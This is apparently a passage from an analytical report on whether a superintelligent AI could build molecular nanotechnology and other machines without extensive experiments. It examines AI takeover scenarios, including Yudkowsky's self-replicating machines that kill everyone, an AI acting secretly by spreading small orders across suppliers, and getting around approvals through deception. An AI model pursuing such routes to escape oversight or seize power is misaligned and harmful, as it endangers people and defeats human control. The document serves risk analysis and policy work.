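ln(0.1) / ln(1 − success rate)

designs. This comes to about 2,300 if one design in a thousand works, but only eight if 27% do. The formula assumes that designs succeed or fail independently, so it is too optimistic for hard targets. In Shanehsazzadeh's study, 44% of the agents' five top-ranked designs bound. If they had been independent, 94% of the sets of five would have contained a binder, but only 27 of 41 sets (66%) did.

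Skipping the tests altogether is much harder. The agents' first choice for each target bound 49% of the time. A device that needed ten different binders, all untested first choices, would have a complete working set in only

0.49¹⁰ ≈ 0.08% of attempts.

Testing 30 candidates for each target would take 300 measurements, which a commercial laboratory can make in one batch. A designer who could also choose the targets would do better. On TREM2, a protein found on immune cells, 72 of the agents' 90 designs bound, including at least nine of the top ten from each of the three sessions.

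## Molecular nanotechnology built without trial and error

People who argue that an AI could skip experiments most often cite molecule-sized machines. If an AI could design self-replicating machines of this kind without experiments, it could gain a new kind of industry before anyone saw it test a prototype. Nobody has built such machines, so the argument depends on how well an AI could predict untested chemistry.

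### Drexler's proposal

Eric Drexler first proposed the machines in 1981, and his exploratory engineering grew out of this work. According to *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), he argued that people who could design proteins could use them to make machinery that holds reactive molecules in exact positions. In ordinary chemistry, huge numbers of molecules collide at random. Drexler's machines, which he called assemblers, would bring molecules together at a chosen point and angle, so that the intended bond formed and others didn't. Ribosomes in cells already do something similar when they make a protein by joining amino acids one at a time, in the order that a gene specifies.

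Ventura points out that people often confuse assemblers with molecular motors, self-replicating machines and factories. A molecular motor has moving parts but doesn't build anything, whereas an assembler builds molecules. An assembler needn't be able to copy itself, and a factory would need many assemblers working together. Chemists have made molecular motors, and three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize for such work, but these motors are still far from a factory that can build other factories.

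In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a project to build one. The Nanofactory Collaboration describes a machine, possibly small enough for a desktop, that would turn simple hydrocarbons such as propane into diamond-like products. Diamond is attractive partly because it is so stiff. Heat makes the tip of any tool jiggle, and the typical distance it strays is

distance = √(kT / stiffness),

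where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature, a tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the 0.15 nanometres between bonded carbon atoms in diamond. With a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre it strays by 0.2 nanometres and could easily hit the wrong atom.

### From simulated tools to real ones

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023) recounts that the collaboration published almost nothing but simulations and theory. One paper examined a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Density functional theory (DFT) predicted that the pair would readily bond to the surface, but that pulling the tool away with the pair still attached would take less energy than leaving the pair behind. In simulations of the atoms' motion, a tool with germanium at its tip failed four times out of five.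 A later paper reported that the germanium tool performed the same operation successfully every time in a more advanced simulation. Only an experiment could show which success rate was closer to the real one.

The project's one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, never got that far. After ten months it had only a few poor images of a diamond surface. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged microscope tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it and move it back. Moriarty switched to silicon. titotal thinks a theorist could easily miss a problem like this. He concluded that the field was fairly dead and that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research.

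Part of that assessment is already out of date. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company whose papers list Freitas and Merkle as co-authors, can now place carbon atoms on silicon by mechanical force. (Optimists have done worse at forecasting. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest.)

*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes CBN's method. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and maps the atoms from a tiny electric current. Researchers rarely know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, so they can't rely on it to react the same way twice. CBN instead uses a flat silicon crystal as the probe and attaches tall tool molecules to the surface below it. Each molecule can image the crystal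 and react with it. To place carbon, the researchers uncap a tool molecule, line it up with the target, switch off the voltage and bring the two together in small steps until a bond forms. When they pull the two apart, a pair of carbon atoms stays on the crystal.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also joined pairs into four-atom chains, a structure nobody had reported before. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, worked on bare silicon, where they both removed silicon atoms and added carbon.

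| Operation | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
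| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

The four operations that Cowie and colleagues counted build a single pattern of eight carbon atoms. At these rates, all four would succeed in about 70% of attempts. A cube of diamond 100 nanometres on a side, far smaller than a bacterium, has about 176 million atoms. One tool placing a pair of atoms every second would take nearly three years to build it. To have a 90% chance of making no mistakes, the tool could fail only about once in a billion transfers. A real factory would use many tools at once and correct its errors. Blue and colleagues have taken a first step towards correcting errors by removing a stray silicon atom. But they work in an ultra-high vacuum at −196°C or colder, and nobody has made a working machine part this way.

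AI has begun to do some of this laboratory work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that positions individual molecules. Adrien's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (2026) reports that the system spent more than 25 hours moving molecules one at a time to build a structure with electronic properties that researchers had chosen in advance.

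DNA is easier to build with, because strands with matching sequences bind to each other and fold into shape on their own. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) describes progress from fixed shapes to structures that move, but lists stability, scale and manufacturing among the remaining barriers.

### How well calculations predicted these reactions

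CBN's experiments also test how far a designer could get by calculation. When a tool pulls back, the carbon pair has one bond to the tool's germanium atom and another to the silicon crystal, and the weaker one should break. Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 electronvolts (eV) for the germanium bond and 5.139 eV for the silicon bond, which implies that the carbon should leave with the tool. In the experiments it nearly always stayed on the silicon. The calculated difference is only about 1.4 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), close to the limit of what good methods can resolve. A more detailed simulation of the whole movement gave the correct result.

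On bare silicon, the same tool placed its carbon only 54% of the time and often tore out a silicon atom instead. Blue and colleagues wanted a tool that would always remove silicon, so they replaced the germanium atom with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. They calculated that the tool's own bond was now about 7 kcal/mol stronger than the bond between carbon and silicon. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

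The second prediction succeeded because its margin was much larger than the likely error, even though the calculation method was no better. This is good evidence that a designer can work around inaccurate calculations by choosing reactions in which one outcome is strongly favored. But Blue and colleagues had already seen the first tool fail, so their success isn't an example of design without trials.

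### Yudkowsky's scenario

Yudkowsky described his scenario in 2008 and returned to it in *AGI ruin* (2022). In it, a superintelligence designs molecular machinery by thought and has existing suppliers make a crude first stage. It uses that stage to build better machinery, and eventually self-replicating machines that could kill everyone, with few or no trials along the way. Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model" because he expects a real superintelligence to find something at least as effective.

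Someone asked him whether the AI would run simulations on computers or work everything out in its head. He answered that there is no sharp difference for a superintelligence, and that it would efficiently compute each thing it needed to know. His answer assumes that an efficient computation exists for each thing, which his critics doubt.

### Whether one bad step sinks the plan

In the post that contains the band-gap example, titotal divided the scenario into five steps: getting people to help, designing the first stage, using it to build the second stage, designing a weapon, and deploying it everywhere at once. titotal counted a step as computable if the AI could do it within the first few tries and with almost no experiments. If even one step is uncomputable, the plan cannot avoid experiments. titotal thought the first step was easy, the second was unlikely to be computable, and the last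 two were probably uncomputable, and put the chance of at least one uncomputable step above 99%.

The 99% is a guess, and titotal says the same of the judgements behind it, but it requires less pessimism about each step than it seems to. If each of five independent steps had a 40% chance of being computable, all five would be computable only about 1% of the time. But the steps are probably not independent, because an AI that could design the first stage without tests would have a better chance of designing the second. If the five steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance that all five were computable would be 40%.

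titotal also set a very high standard for the last two steps, which have to kill practically everyone on the first attempt. An AI could do terrible damage without meeting it. And an uncomputable step, as titotal defines it, is one that needs experiments, so the AI could still complete it by doing them. titotal accepts this, and concludes that such a plan would take longer and give people more chances to notice it. The argument is convincing against a plan with no experiments at all, but much weaker against one with a few hundred.

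### Unfamiliar parts and inaccurate codes

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that an AI couldn't build nanobots on the first try because it would lack well-studied parts. The post also argues that an AI couldn't easily hide the necessary research inside harmless projects, since experiments that don't involve nanomachines reveal little about how nanomachines behave. Living cells wouldn't be a simple alternative, because although they replicate, making them communicate and follow complex instructions would be a large research project.

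This objection was strong when nobody had any parts, and it gets weaker as laboratories measure them. CBN now has tools with known success rates over hundreds of attempts. An AI that read the company's papers would know much more than one that had read everything in print in 2023. It still wouldn't have the data underlying the work on bare silicon, because CBN keeps that data as intellectual property. A handful of reactions on silicon is also far too few for a factory.

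In an online discussion of titotal's argument, the founder of another molecular nanotechnology project wrote that existing simulation codes are far too imprecise to find movements that reliably build diamond-like structures. The simulations take days or weeks, and their errors are often larger than the energy differences that decide which reaction happens. It is also hard to get experiments to match even the simulations' simplified conditions. The founder reported that some of Freitas and Merkle's simulated reactions went differently in the laboratory, and expected years of laboratory work, whether a human or a machine did it.

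This testimony deserves weight because it comes from someone who is trying to build the technology and would benefit if simulation were enough. CBN's nearly equal bond strengths show the same problem. But the founder overstated the theoretical limits. Chemists routinely use coupled cluster, whose running time grows as N⁷, on small molecules, yet the founder claimed that a code with that scaling could handle nothing bigger than helium. Carbon, silicon and hydrogen are also among the easier elements to calculate, although bonds that are about to break are harder than bonds at rest.

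The founder's best point was that if an AI invented a fast new way to simulate these reactions, it would have few measurements to check the results against, whereas AlphaFold's developers had many. Others in the discussion suggested checking the method's results against slower methods and published data, but that would miss errors that appear only in reactions nobody has tried.

### What biology and protein folding show

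Defenders of the scenario often point to living cells, which prove that molecular machines can copy themselves using common materials. But cells don't show that a stiff, diamond-like version could outdo life, or that anyone could design one without tests, since cells themselves evolved through an enormous amount of trial and error. *Grey goo is unlikely* lists some physical difficulties. For example, a tiny machine can't melt its material as a 3D printer does, because it can't keep one part much hotter than another. Heat spreads across a micrometre of water in about ten microseconds. A machine made of rare elements would also have trouble getting enough of them. Even for algae and bacteria, a shortage of iron often limits growth.

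People in this debate disagree less about what is possible than its tone suggests. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in a reply to titotal, and titotal himself both gave about a 95% chance that something self-replicating and better than existing life is physically possible. They disagreed about diamond-like machines, to which Kokotajlo gave 80% and titotal at most 10%. Kokotajlo also gave about a 50% chance that a million superintelligences, with a cooperative nation working for them, could build a powerful nanofactory of some material within a few years. He admitted that this number was a guess, and it allows for many experiments, so it doesn't support the claim that nanotechnology could be built without trial and error.

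Yudkowsky himself replied with the example of protein folding. In 2008, he says, people told him that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could choose special proteins that fold predictably, but AlphaFold 2 later predicted the shapes of natural ones. He thinks the arguments against nanotechnology would have ruled out AlphaFold too.

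He is right that people were too confident about what couldn't be computed, and the success of designed proteins supports his point about special cases. The first stage in his scenario is also made of proteins, the molecules that designers now predict best, which strengthens his case. But AlphaFold was trained on decades of measurements, and most of today's successful designs only have to bind to a target. A first-stage factory would have to carry out many controlled chemical reactions in the right order, and designing it would be closer to designing enzymes.

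A designer can also allow for error. One participant in the debate suggested that if bond strengths are uncertain by 5%, the machine can apply 10% more energy than it needs. This works when only one bond can break. CBN's first tool strained several bonds at once, and pulling harder wouldn't have determined which broke first. The designer needs a large difference between the right reaction and every wrong one, as in the redesigned tool, and has to find one at each step.

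Another reply is that human scientists' failure to derive a model from basic physics doesn't mean a superintelligence would fail. This is true, and recent progress on the FeMo-cofactor is a good reason not to treat today's methods as a limit. But the reply only removes an argument against the scenario. To support the scenario, someone would have to show that a computer could get one of its steps right in a practical amount of time, and its defenders haven't done this for any step. Critics haven't proved that any step is impossible either, but the defenders have more to prove because the scenario needs every step to work.

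Drexler himself doesn't expect engineers to calculate everything they need to know. In *Radical Abundance*, he notes that they still measure the strength of a particular grade of steel instead of calculating it. A reader quoted this passage in reply to *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*.

### Using the first stage as a laboratory

An AI might not need accurate predictions for the later stages if the machines built in the first stage could run experiments. Small machines can work very quickly: an arm 100 nanometres long, moving at only one centimetre per second, travels its own length in 10 microseconds and could in principle try tens of thousands of reactions per second. Many copies could try different designs at the same time. Even titotal thinks mistakes would matter little at this point.

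This is probably the best reply to the claim that nanotechnology must take decades, but it speeds up trial and error rather than removing the need for it. It also doesn't help with building the first stage because, as titotal remarks, a nanofactory can't speed up experiments for someone who is still trying to make one. The machinery would also need a way to show whether each experiment worked. CBN's researchers check whether a reaction happened by taking a new image after each approach, which requires a microscope in a vacuum chamber. A simple protein machine in a liquid would need some other way to detect success, such as a product that glows.

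The first stage is therefore where the scenario most needs an accurate prediction, or else a laboratory that can test many variants.

### Why the risk doesn't depend on nanotechnology

Even if this scenario is unlikely, advanced AI may still be dangerous. In the discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal said that the post examined one proposed method and was not meant to debunk AI risk as a whole. *Making Nanobots* grants that an AI could probably find much easier ways to kill most people, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that it could gain control of institutions by turning people against each other.

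The post's author thinks nanotechnology matters for the narrower reason that self-replicating machines could replace the people who run an AI's power stations and make its chips. Until an AI has a replacement for those workers, killing everyone would leave it without them, so it has a reason to keep people alive and cooperative. Ordinary robots and automated factories could eventually fill that role too, and engineers already know how to build those.

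## How fast an AI could go from design to working machine

An AI could finish a design in an afternoon and then wait three weeks for the parts. The time it takes to get from an idea to a useful number of machines is roughly

total time = thinking + computing + rounds × (making + testing) + scaling up,

where a round means building something, measuring it and correcting the design. Faster thought shortens the thinking directly. It may also reduce the number of rounds, because a better design needs fewer corrections. People disagree mostly about how far it could shorten the rest.

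### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share p of the time speeds up s times and the rest doesn't change, the whole speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If thinking takes up 90% of a project's time, thinking 100 times faster makes the project 9.2 times faster. Even instant thought makes it only 10 times faster, because the other 10% takes as long as before.

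Yudkowsky and Soares accept this reasoning. In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, which is only 2.5 times faster overall.

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), Duraisamy applied the law to whole fields of research. He guessed that AI could speed up about 90% of the work in pure mathematics, which would limit the overall speedup to tenfold. For commercial aviation he guessed 30%, which would limit it to 1.4 times, because manufacturers would still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and set up production lines. He gave no figure for drugs, but expected that an AI would design promising molecules in hours and that trials would then take years.

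These shares are rough guesses, and Duraisamy warns that they could change as AI improves. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. It reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October 2026 published manuscripts covering 372 families of results. An average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Many of the proofs came in a form that a computer can check, so AI sped up part of the checking as well as the discovery. Human review and correction then became the slow part.

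An AI could also speed up the physical work. If thinking takes 90% of a project's time and becomes instant, and the AI finds a way to do the remaining 10% five times faster, the whole project goes 50 times faster. Amdahl's law sets a firm limit on the overall speedup only when some of the work can't be sped up.

Economists have a more flexible version, in which plentiful thinking can partly replace a scarce resource. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies it to AI research with a fixed supply of computing power. Published estimates of how well workers can replace equipment imply that unlimited thinking would speed up this research by 2 to about 100 times. The post argues that a limit below 10 is implausible. The estimates come from modest changes in the number of workers and don't cover workers who become cleverer or think faster. They also mostly measure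 short-term effects, before firms have had time to reorganise.

A commenter on the post gave a reason to distrust such limits. The commenter imagined an AI company with today's computers but only one employee, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than normal. The same formula would predict that billions of superintelligences could work only about four times faster than Bob, but real AI companies already work much faster than that. However, according to the post, a washing-machine factory has no obvious equivalent of running a smaller experiment, so the limits may be tighter for physical products than for software.

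### Luuk's model of the experimental bottleneck

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) tried to calculate how much intelligence helps when every advance needs a test. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, imagines a researcher who tests one hypothesis at a time. The researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability b and otherwise picks at random. A random pick is useful with probability r, the share of available hypotheses that would prove useful. The overall chance of picking a useful hypothesis is therefore b + (1 − b)r.

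If an ordinary researcher has skill b0 and a superintelligence has skill b1, the superintelligence finds the next useful hypothesis faster by a factor of

M = [b1 + (1 − b1)r] / [b0 + (1 − b0)r].

Luuk sets b0 at 0.1 for the ordinary researcher and b1 at 0.9 for the superintelligence. If one hypothesis in 20 is useful, M = 0.905 / 0.145, or about 6.2. If they are all useful, M is 1, because anyone can pick a good one. As useful hypotheses become rarer, M rises towards its upper limit of b1/b0, which is 9 here.

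He then ran simulations with 100 real hypotheses, some of which could be tested only after others had been confirmed. Most versions also included useless hypotheses, up to nine for every real one. A digital test took 1 unit of time and a physical test took 100. Two versions added slow official approvals for ten of the most important tests.

| Situation | Ordinary researcher | Superintelligence | Gain |
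|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts known, no useless hypotheses | 22 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Most facts known, many useless hypotheses | 98 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| Few facts known, digital tests | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| The same, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Few facts known, physical tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| The same, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Without approvals, a researcher who always chose the best hypothesis still needed 902 units of time with physical tests, compared with 9.4 with digital ones. This gap mostly reflects Luuk's assumption that physical tests take a hundred times as long. The number of tests is more informative. The perfect researcher needed only about nine physical tests, which would take nine days at a day each or three years at four months each, and the model doesn't show which is more realistic.

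The limit of 9 also depends on the skill that Luuk assigned to the ordinary researcher. The superintelligence was 82 times faster with physical tests than a researcher who chose almost entirely at random. Nobody has measured b for human scientists.

A more serious weakness is that the model assumes every step needs its own test, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could settle many questions without testing them. Luuk replies that predictions become knowledge only once someone confirms them, citing the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. But an engineer doesn't need to confirm each fact separately. If a machine works when first switched on, that one test has checked all its designers' assumptions together, or at least shown that any mistakes fell within its safety margins.

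Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's "strongest structural commitment". He argues that an AI would also have to test any new method of testing, which takes time. He accepts that later tests could then be much faster, and that his simulation leaves out this possibility.

### Ways to get answers sooner

Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways a fast thinker could shorten the testing, such as finding a quicker test that is just as reliable. Engineers already do this when they age products in an oven. If a part fails through a chemical reaction with an energy barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, it ages about 96 times faster at 85°C than at 25°C, so 38 days in the oven are equivalent to ten years of use. But the engineers have to know the size of the barrier. If it is really 0.5 electronvolts, the same 38 days are equivalent to less than three years.

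An AI could also save time by running many quick, unreliable tests side by side. If a test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority answer from 21 such tests is right about 97% of the time. This only works if the tests go wrong for different reasons. If mice respond to a drug differently from people, testing more mice won't reveal the difference.

Researchers can also answer many questions with a single set of tests. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. A laboratory could mix the compounds into ten overlapping pools, with each compound in a different combination of pools, and test all ten pools at once. Ten yes-or-no results have 1,024 possible patterns, so the pattern identifies the compound. The results get messy if several compounds work or if they interfere with one another. In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue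 that an AI would benefit from accepting messy data, because untangling them would take it less time than running more tests.

The AI could also save time by building several versions of a design at once. Most complex chips need a second version, so it could send the factory three different versions at the start. If each had a 50% chance of working and their faults were unrelated, there would be an 88% chance that at least one worked. Versions from the same designer would probably share some faults, which would lower that chance.

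More ambitiously, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could build better equipment for experiments. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, it might order one bacterium with the genes to make them all. It might even design bacteria that respond to radio signals, so it wouldn't have to wait for people to carry out its instructions. Nobody has made such a bacterium, and developing one would itself take experiments.

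Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which set out to read all of a person's DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment. Anyone who had judged the project by its early pace would have expected it to take far longer.

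Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of developing an approved drug, after inflation, has roughly doubled every nine years, even as reading a genome has become several orders of magnitude cheaper. Better computational design hasn't reversed this rise, partly because trials need patients, staff and monitoring. Better machines can read DNA faster, but if a disease develops over a year, doctors still have to follow patients for about a year unless they find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

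Luuk also points out that running tests in parallel produces more results per month but doesn't make the first result arrive sooner. Extra laboratories don't help much if each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

### What automated laboratories achieved

A project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks shows both effects. The researchers connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston and asked it to find a cheaper recipe for making protein without living cells. Such a recipe combines DNA, the contents of broken-up bacteria and dozens of other ingredients. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes in six months. The best one made a standard test protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the previous record. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of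 cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) puts the number of recipes tested higher, at more than 36,000.

By the lower count, the laboratory tested about 160 recipes a day. *Infrastructure First* (2026) reports that a chemist doing organic synthesis by hand, which is a different kind of work, rarely completes more than about ten reactions a day. The same paper describes an automated system that can make up to 6,048 thin films a day, or one every 14 seconds.

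In six months, GPT-5 completed only six rounds of running reactions and learning from the results. Each reaction ran for about 20 hours, so six rounds would have taken five days if that had been the only delay. Much of the remaining time presumably went on running as many as 146 plates of reactions per round, buying ingredients that GPT-5 had requested, and fixing problems, such as liquids that were hard for the robots to dispense accurately. A faster-thinking AI might have chosen smaller batches and more rounds.

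People also prepared and loaded the ingredients, and halfway through they improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, which makes it hard to tell how much of the later progress was due to GPT-5. After the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access and relevant papers, including one describing the previous record, it took three rounds and two months to beat that record. GPT-5 also made some silly mistakes. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that it once specified a negative amount of water. The laboratory ran the experiments anyway, with slightly more liquid than planned.

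The results also show that a quick test can mislead. The robots used small wells, which let in less oxygen than the larger tubes used for the final comparison. The cheapest recipe produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in a tube but only 0.29 in a small well. Of the six best recipes, the one that produced the most in the small wells came fifth in the tubes. Smith and colleagues could easily have chosen the wrong recipe if they hadn't retested promising ones by hand in tubes.

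This kind of testing is now cheap. In March 2026 Ginkgo Bioworks opened its laboratory to outside customers, with prices starting at $39 per run, so an AI wouldn't need its own laboratory for experiments that the robots can already do. DeBardeleben expects such laboratories to help most where researchers can standardise the samples, instruments and procedures, and least in fields that depend on unique observations or large facilities. That makes them well suited to testing a new enzyme but not a new rocket engine.

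### Making parts and building factories

To build a single prototype, the AI could use existing suppliers. A machine shop can often deliver a simple metal part within days, while a new chip takes months. A new facility can take several years. The US Department of Energy is paying Ginkgo Bioworks to build a laboratory where 97 robots will speed up experiments, and Scientific American reports that it should be operating by 2030.

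Going from one machine to a million takes 20 doublings. That is 20 years if the machines, or the factories that make them, double once a year, and 40 weeks if they double every two weeks. Existing industry can shorten this a lot by starting with thousands of machines instead of one, as long as the new machine is similar enough to something that factories already make.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, partly because there would be no workers for more factories. A robot economy could build its own workers and put nearly all its output into growth. Binder found that such an economy, using 2017 production methods, could double its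 physical output in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

Growth would be slower at first, because there are few robots today and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects the whole economy to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two. These estimates assume no new technology, so they don't depend on whether an AI can replace experiments. However, they require robots that can do factory and construction work reliably, and in 2026 robots could do so for only a narrow range of tasks.

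With better technology it could go much faster. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder looked at the energy supply, which would limit growth the most with current methods. Solar panels have to produce enough energy to make their replacements before the supply can grow, which takes

payback time = energy needed to build the system / energy it produces per day.

Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate this much energy, largely because they contain a lot of material to help them last 25 years outdoors. Binder designed a much lighter system that has to last only one year. With storage and 1,000 km power lines, it would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. After adding the energy needed to build the factories and the delays in building them, he estimated that the system could double every 16 days. Other versions took 9 to 23 days.

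This calculation is for a system that nobody has built. It assumes abundant robot labour, a type of solar cell that isn't yet in large-scale production, and decades of engineering progress. It also covers only energy. Binder thinks robots and computer chips could be harder to produce quickly, since they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. His work makes a good case that an energy shortage wouldn't prevent an economy from doubling in weeks, but it doesn't show that the whole economy could grow that fast.

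### Forecasts of speed

The fastest forecasts combine new technology with rapid growth. Epoch AI quotes Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to need no more than a year or two to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AIs could quickly become far better than human experts, but doubts that anyone has shown how long such technologies would then take to develop.

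Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. In the first, AIs direct human workers, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers and could copy themselves about once a year using current physical technology. In the third, nanotechnology leads to machines that eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. The evidence for the third stage comes from trends in how costs fall with experience and from comparisons with living things, neither of which shows how long such machines would take to invent.

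Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more cautious about physical work. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), they point out that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. An AI company could supply the extra research hours by running more copies of an AI researcher, but the copies would still have to wait for experiments. The researchers write that physical steps such as making better chips "cannot be sped up arbitrarily", but they don't estimate how long the delays would be.

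In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast it has effects. Their argument fits a drug that needs approval or an airliner that needs customers. It applies less well to an AI acting in secret, which wouldn't wait for an organisation to change its habits but would still need someone to make the parts.

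These forecasts conflict less than they appear to because they cover different things. Binder estimates how fast factories could multiply without any inventions, while Cotra estimates how soon the inventions would arrive. Even if industry starts slowly, a dangerous device could be ready early, since building one device doesn't require an industrial economy. Cotra's forecast depends most on how many rounds of experiments are needed, and nobody has good evidence about that for nanotechnology.

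### Estimating one machine at a time

To make the disagreement more concrete, Epoch AI proposes picking one technology and defining it exactly, stating what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and then estimating the time and resources the AI would need. The only public example Epoch AI could think of is Binder's work on solar power.

Suppose an AI must design a small water pump that can lift 10 litres a minute by five metres and run for five years, and then produce 1,000 of them. The pump has a new type of impeller, the spinning part that pushes the water. The AI is as good as the best human engineers but thinks 100 times faster. It can order parts from ordinary suppliers and use a robotic test bench, but it has no factory. The table gives invented but reasonable times in days.

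| Stage | Human engineers | Same plan, faster thinking | Plan changed to save time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Computing | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Making prototypes | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Testing | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Moulds and production | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 260 | 161 | 76 |

Thinking 100 times faster makes the project only 1.6 times faster, as Amdahl's law predicts. The AI gains more by changing the plan. It rents extra computers and orders six different prototypes at once instead of three in succession. It then tests them side by side under harsher conditions that wear them out sooner. When testing begins, it also orders moulds for the two most promising designs, which wastes one mould but saves 30 days because half of the production time overlaps with the tests.

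The estimate depends heavily on the number of prototype rounds. If all six prototypes fail, making and testing another set adds 40 days. But an AI that needed only one pump, and didn't need it to last five years, could have one on day 16.

An experienced engineer could replace the invented numbers for a pump with realistic ones in an afternoon. For a molecular factory, nobody knows whether the first stage would take five rounds or 5,000, or whether a round would last an hour or a month. An estimate for such a machine should therefore cover a huge range, but it would still be useful for showing which measurements would narrow that range most. Success rates for placing single atoms, like those CBN Nano Technologies has begun to publish, are good measurements to start with.

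Epoch AI argues that even if people can't predict what a superintelligence would do, they can start by considering a billion AIs that are each as good as the best human experts. If those AIs could build the machine within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, a superintelligence might still manage it, but both sides of the debate would know which step it had to do better.

### Time to notice and respond

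Physical testing lets other people see what an AI is doing, but only if they are looking. In the pump example, most of the 76 days pass at suppliers and on test benches, and each order leaves a record, but an order for six pump parts would not alarm anyone. Small experiments are also cheap. At Ginkgo Bioworks' lowest price, 300 runs would cost less than $12,000. To spot a threat, suppliers would have to know who their customers were and recognise a dangerous combination of orders, possibly spread over several companies.

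Large projects, such as a chip factory or enough solar panels to double the power supply, would be much harder to hide, and their construction would give governments months or years to react. But governments would also have a strong reason to let the building continue. Binder points out that a country with a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year would produce four times as much as its rival.

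Luuk's simulations suggest that required approvals would slow a superintelligence more than they would slow people. With digital tests, ten approvals made the superintelligence take nearly five times as long, but the ordinary researcher only 1.6 times as long. This is Amdahl's law again, because the superintelligence wastes little time on bad ideas, so waiting for approval takes up most of its schedule. With physical tests, the superintelligence took 1.9 times as long and the researcher 1.15 times. In the model, though, the AI can't get around an approval by deceiving someone or using a different supplier.

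Approvals for laboratory work would also not prevent harm that needs no laboratory, such as an attack on computer networks. Luuk warns that companies have a commercial reason to weaken any check that slows them down. A few extra weeks is long enough for a laboratory to refuse an order, but rarely long enough for a legislature to pass a law on which orders laboratories must refuse. If AI-designed machines take weeks instead of years, the rules have to be in place before the first order arrives.
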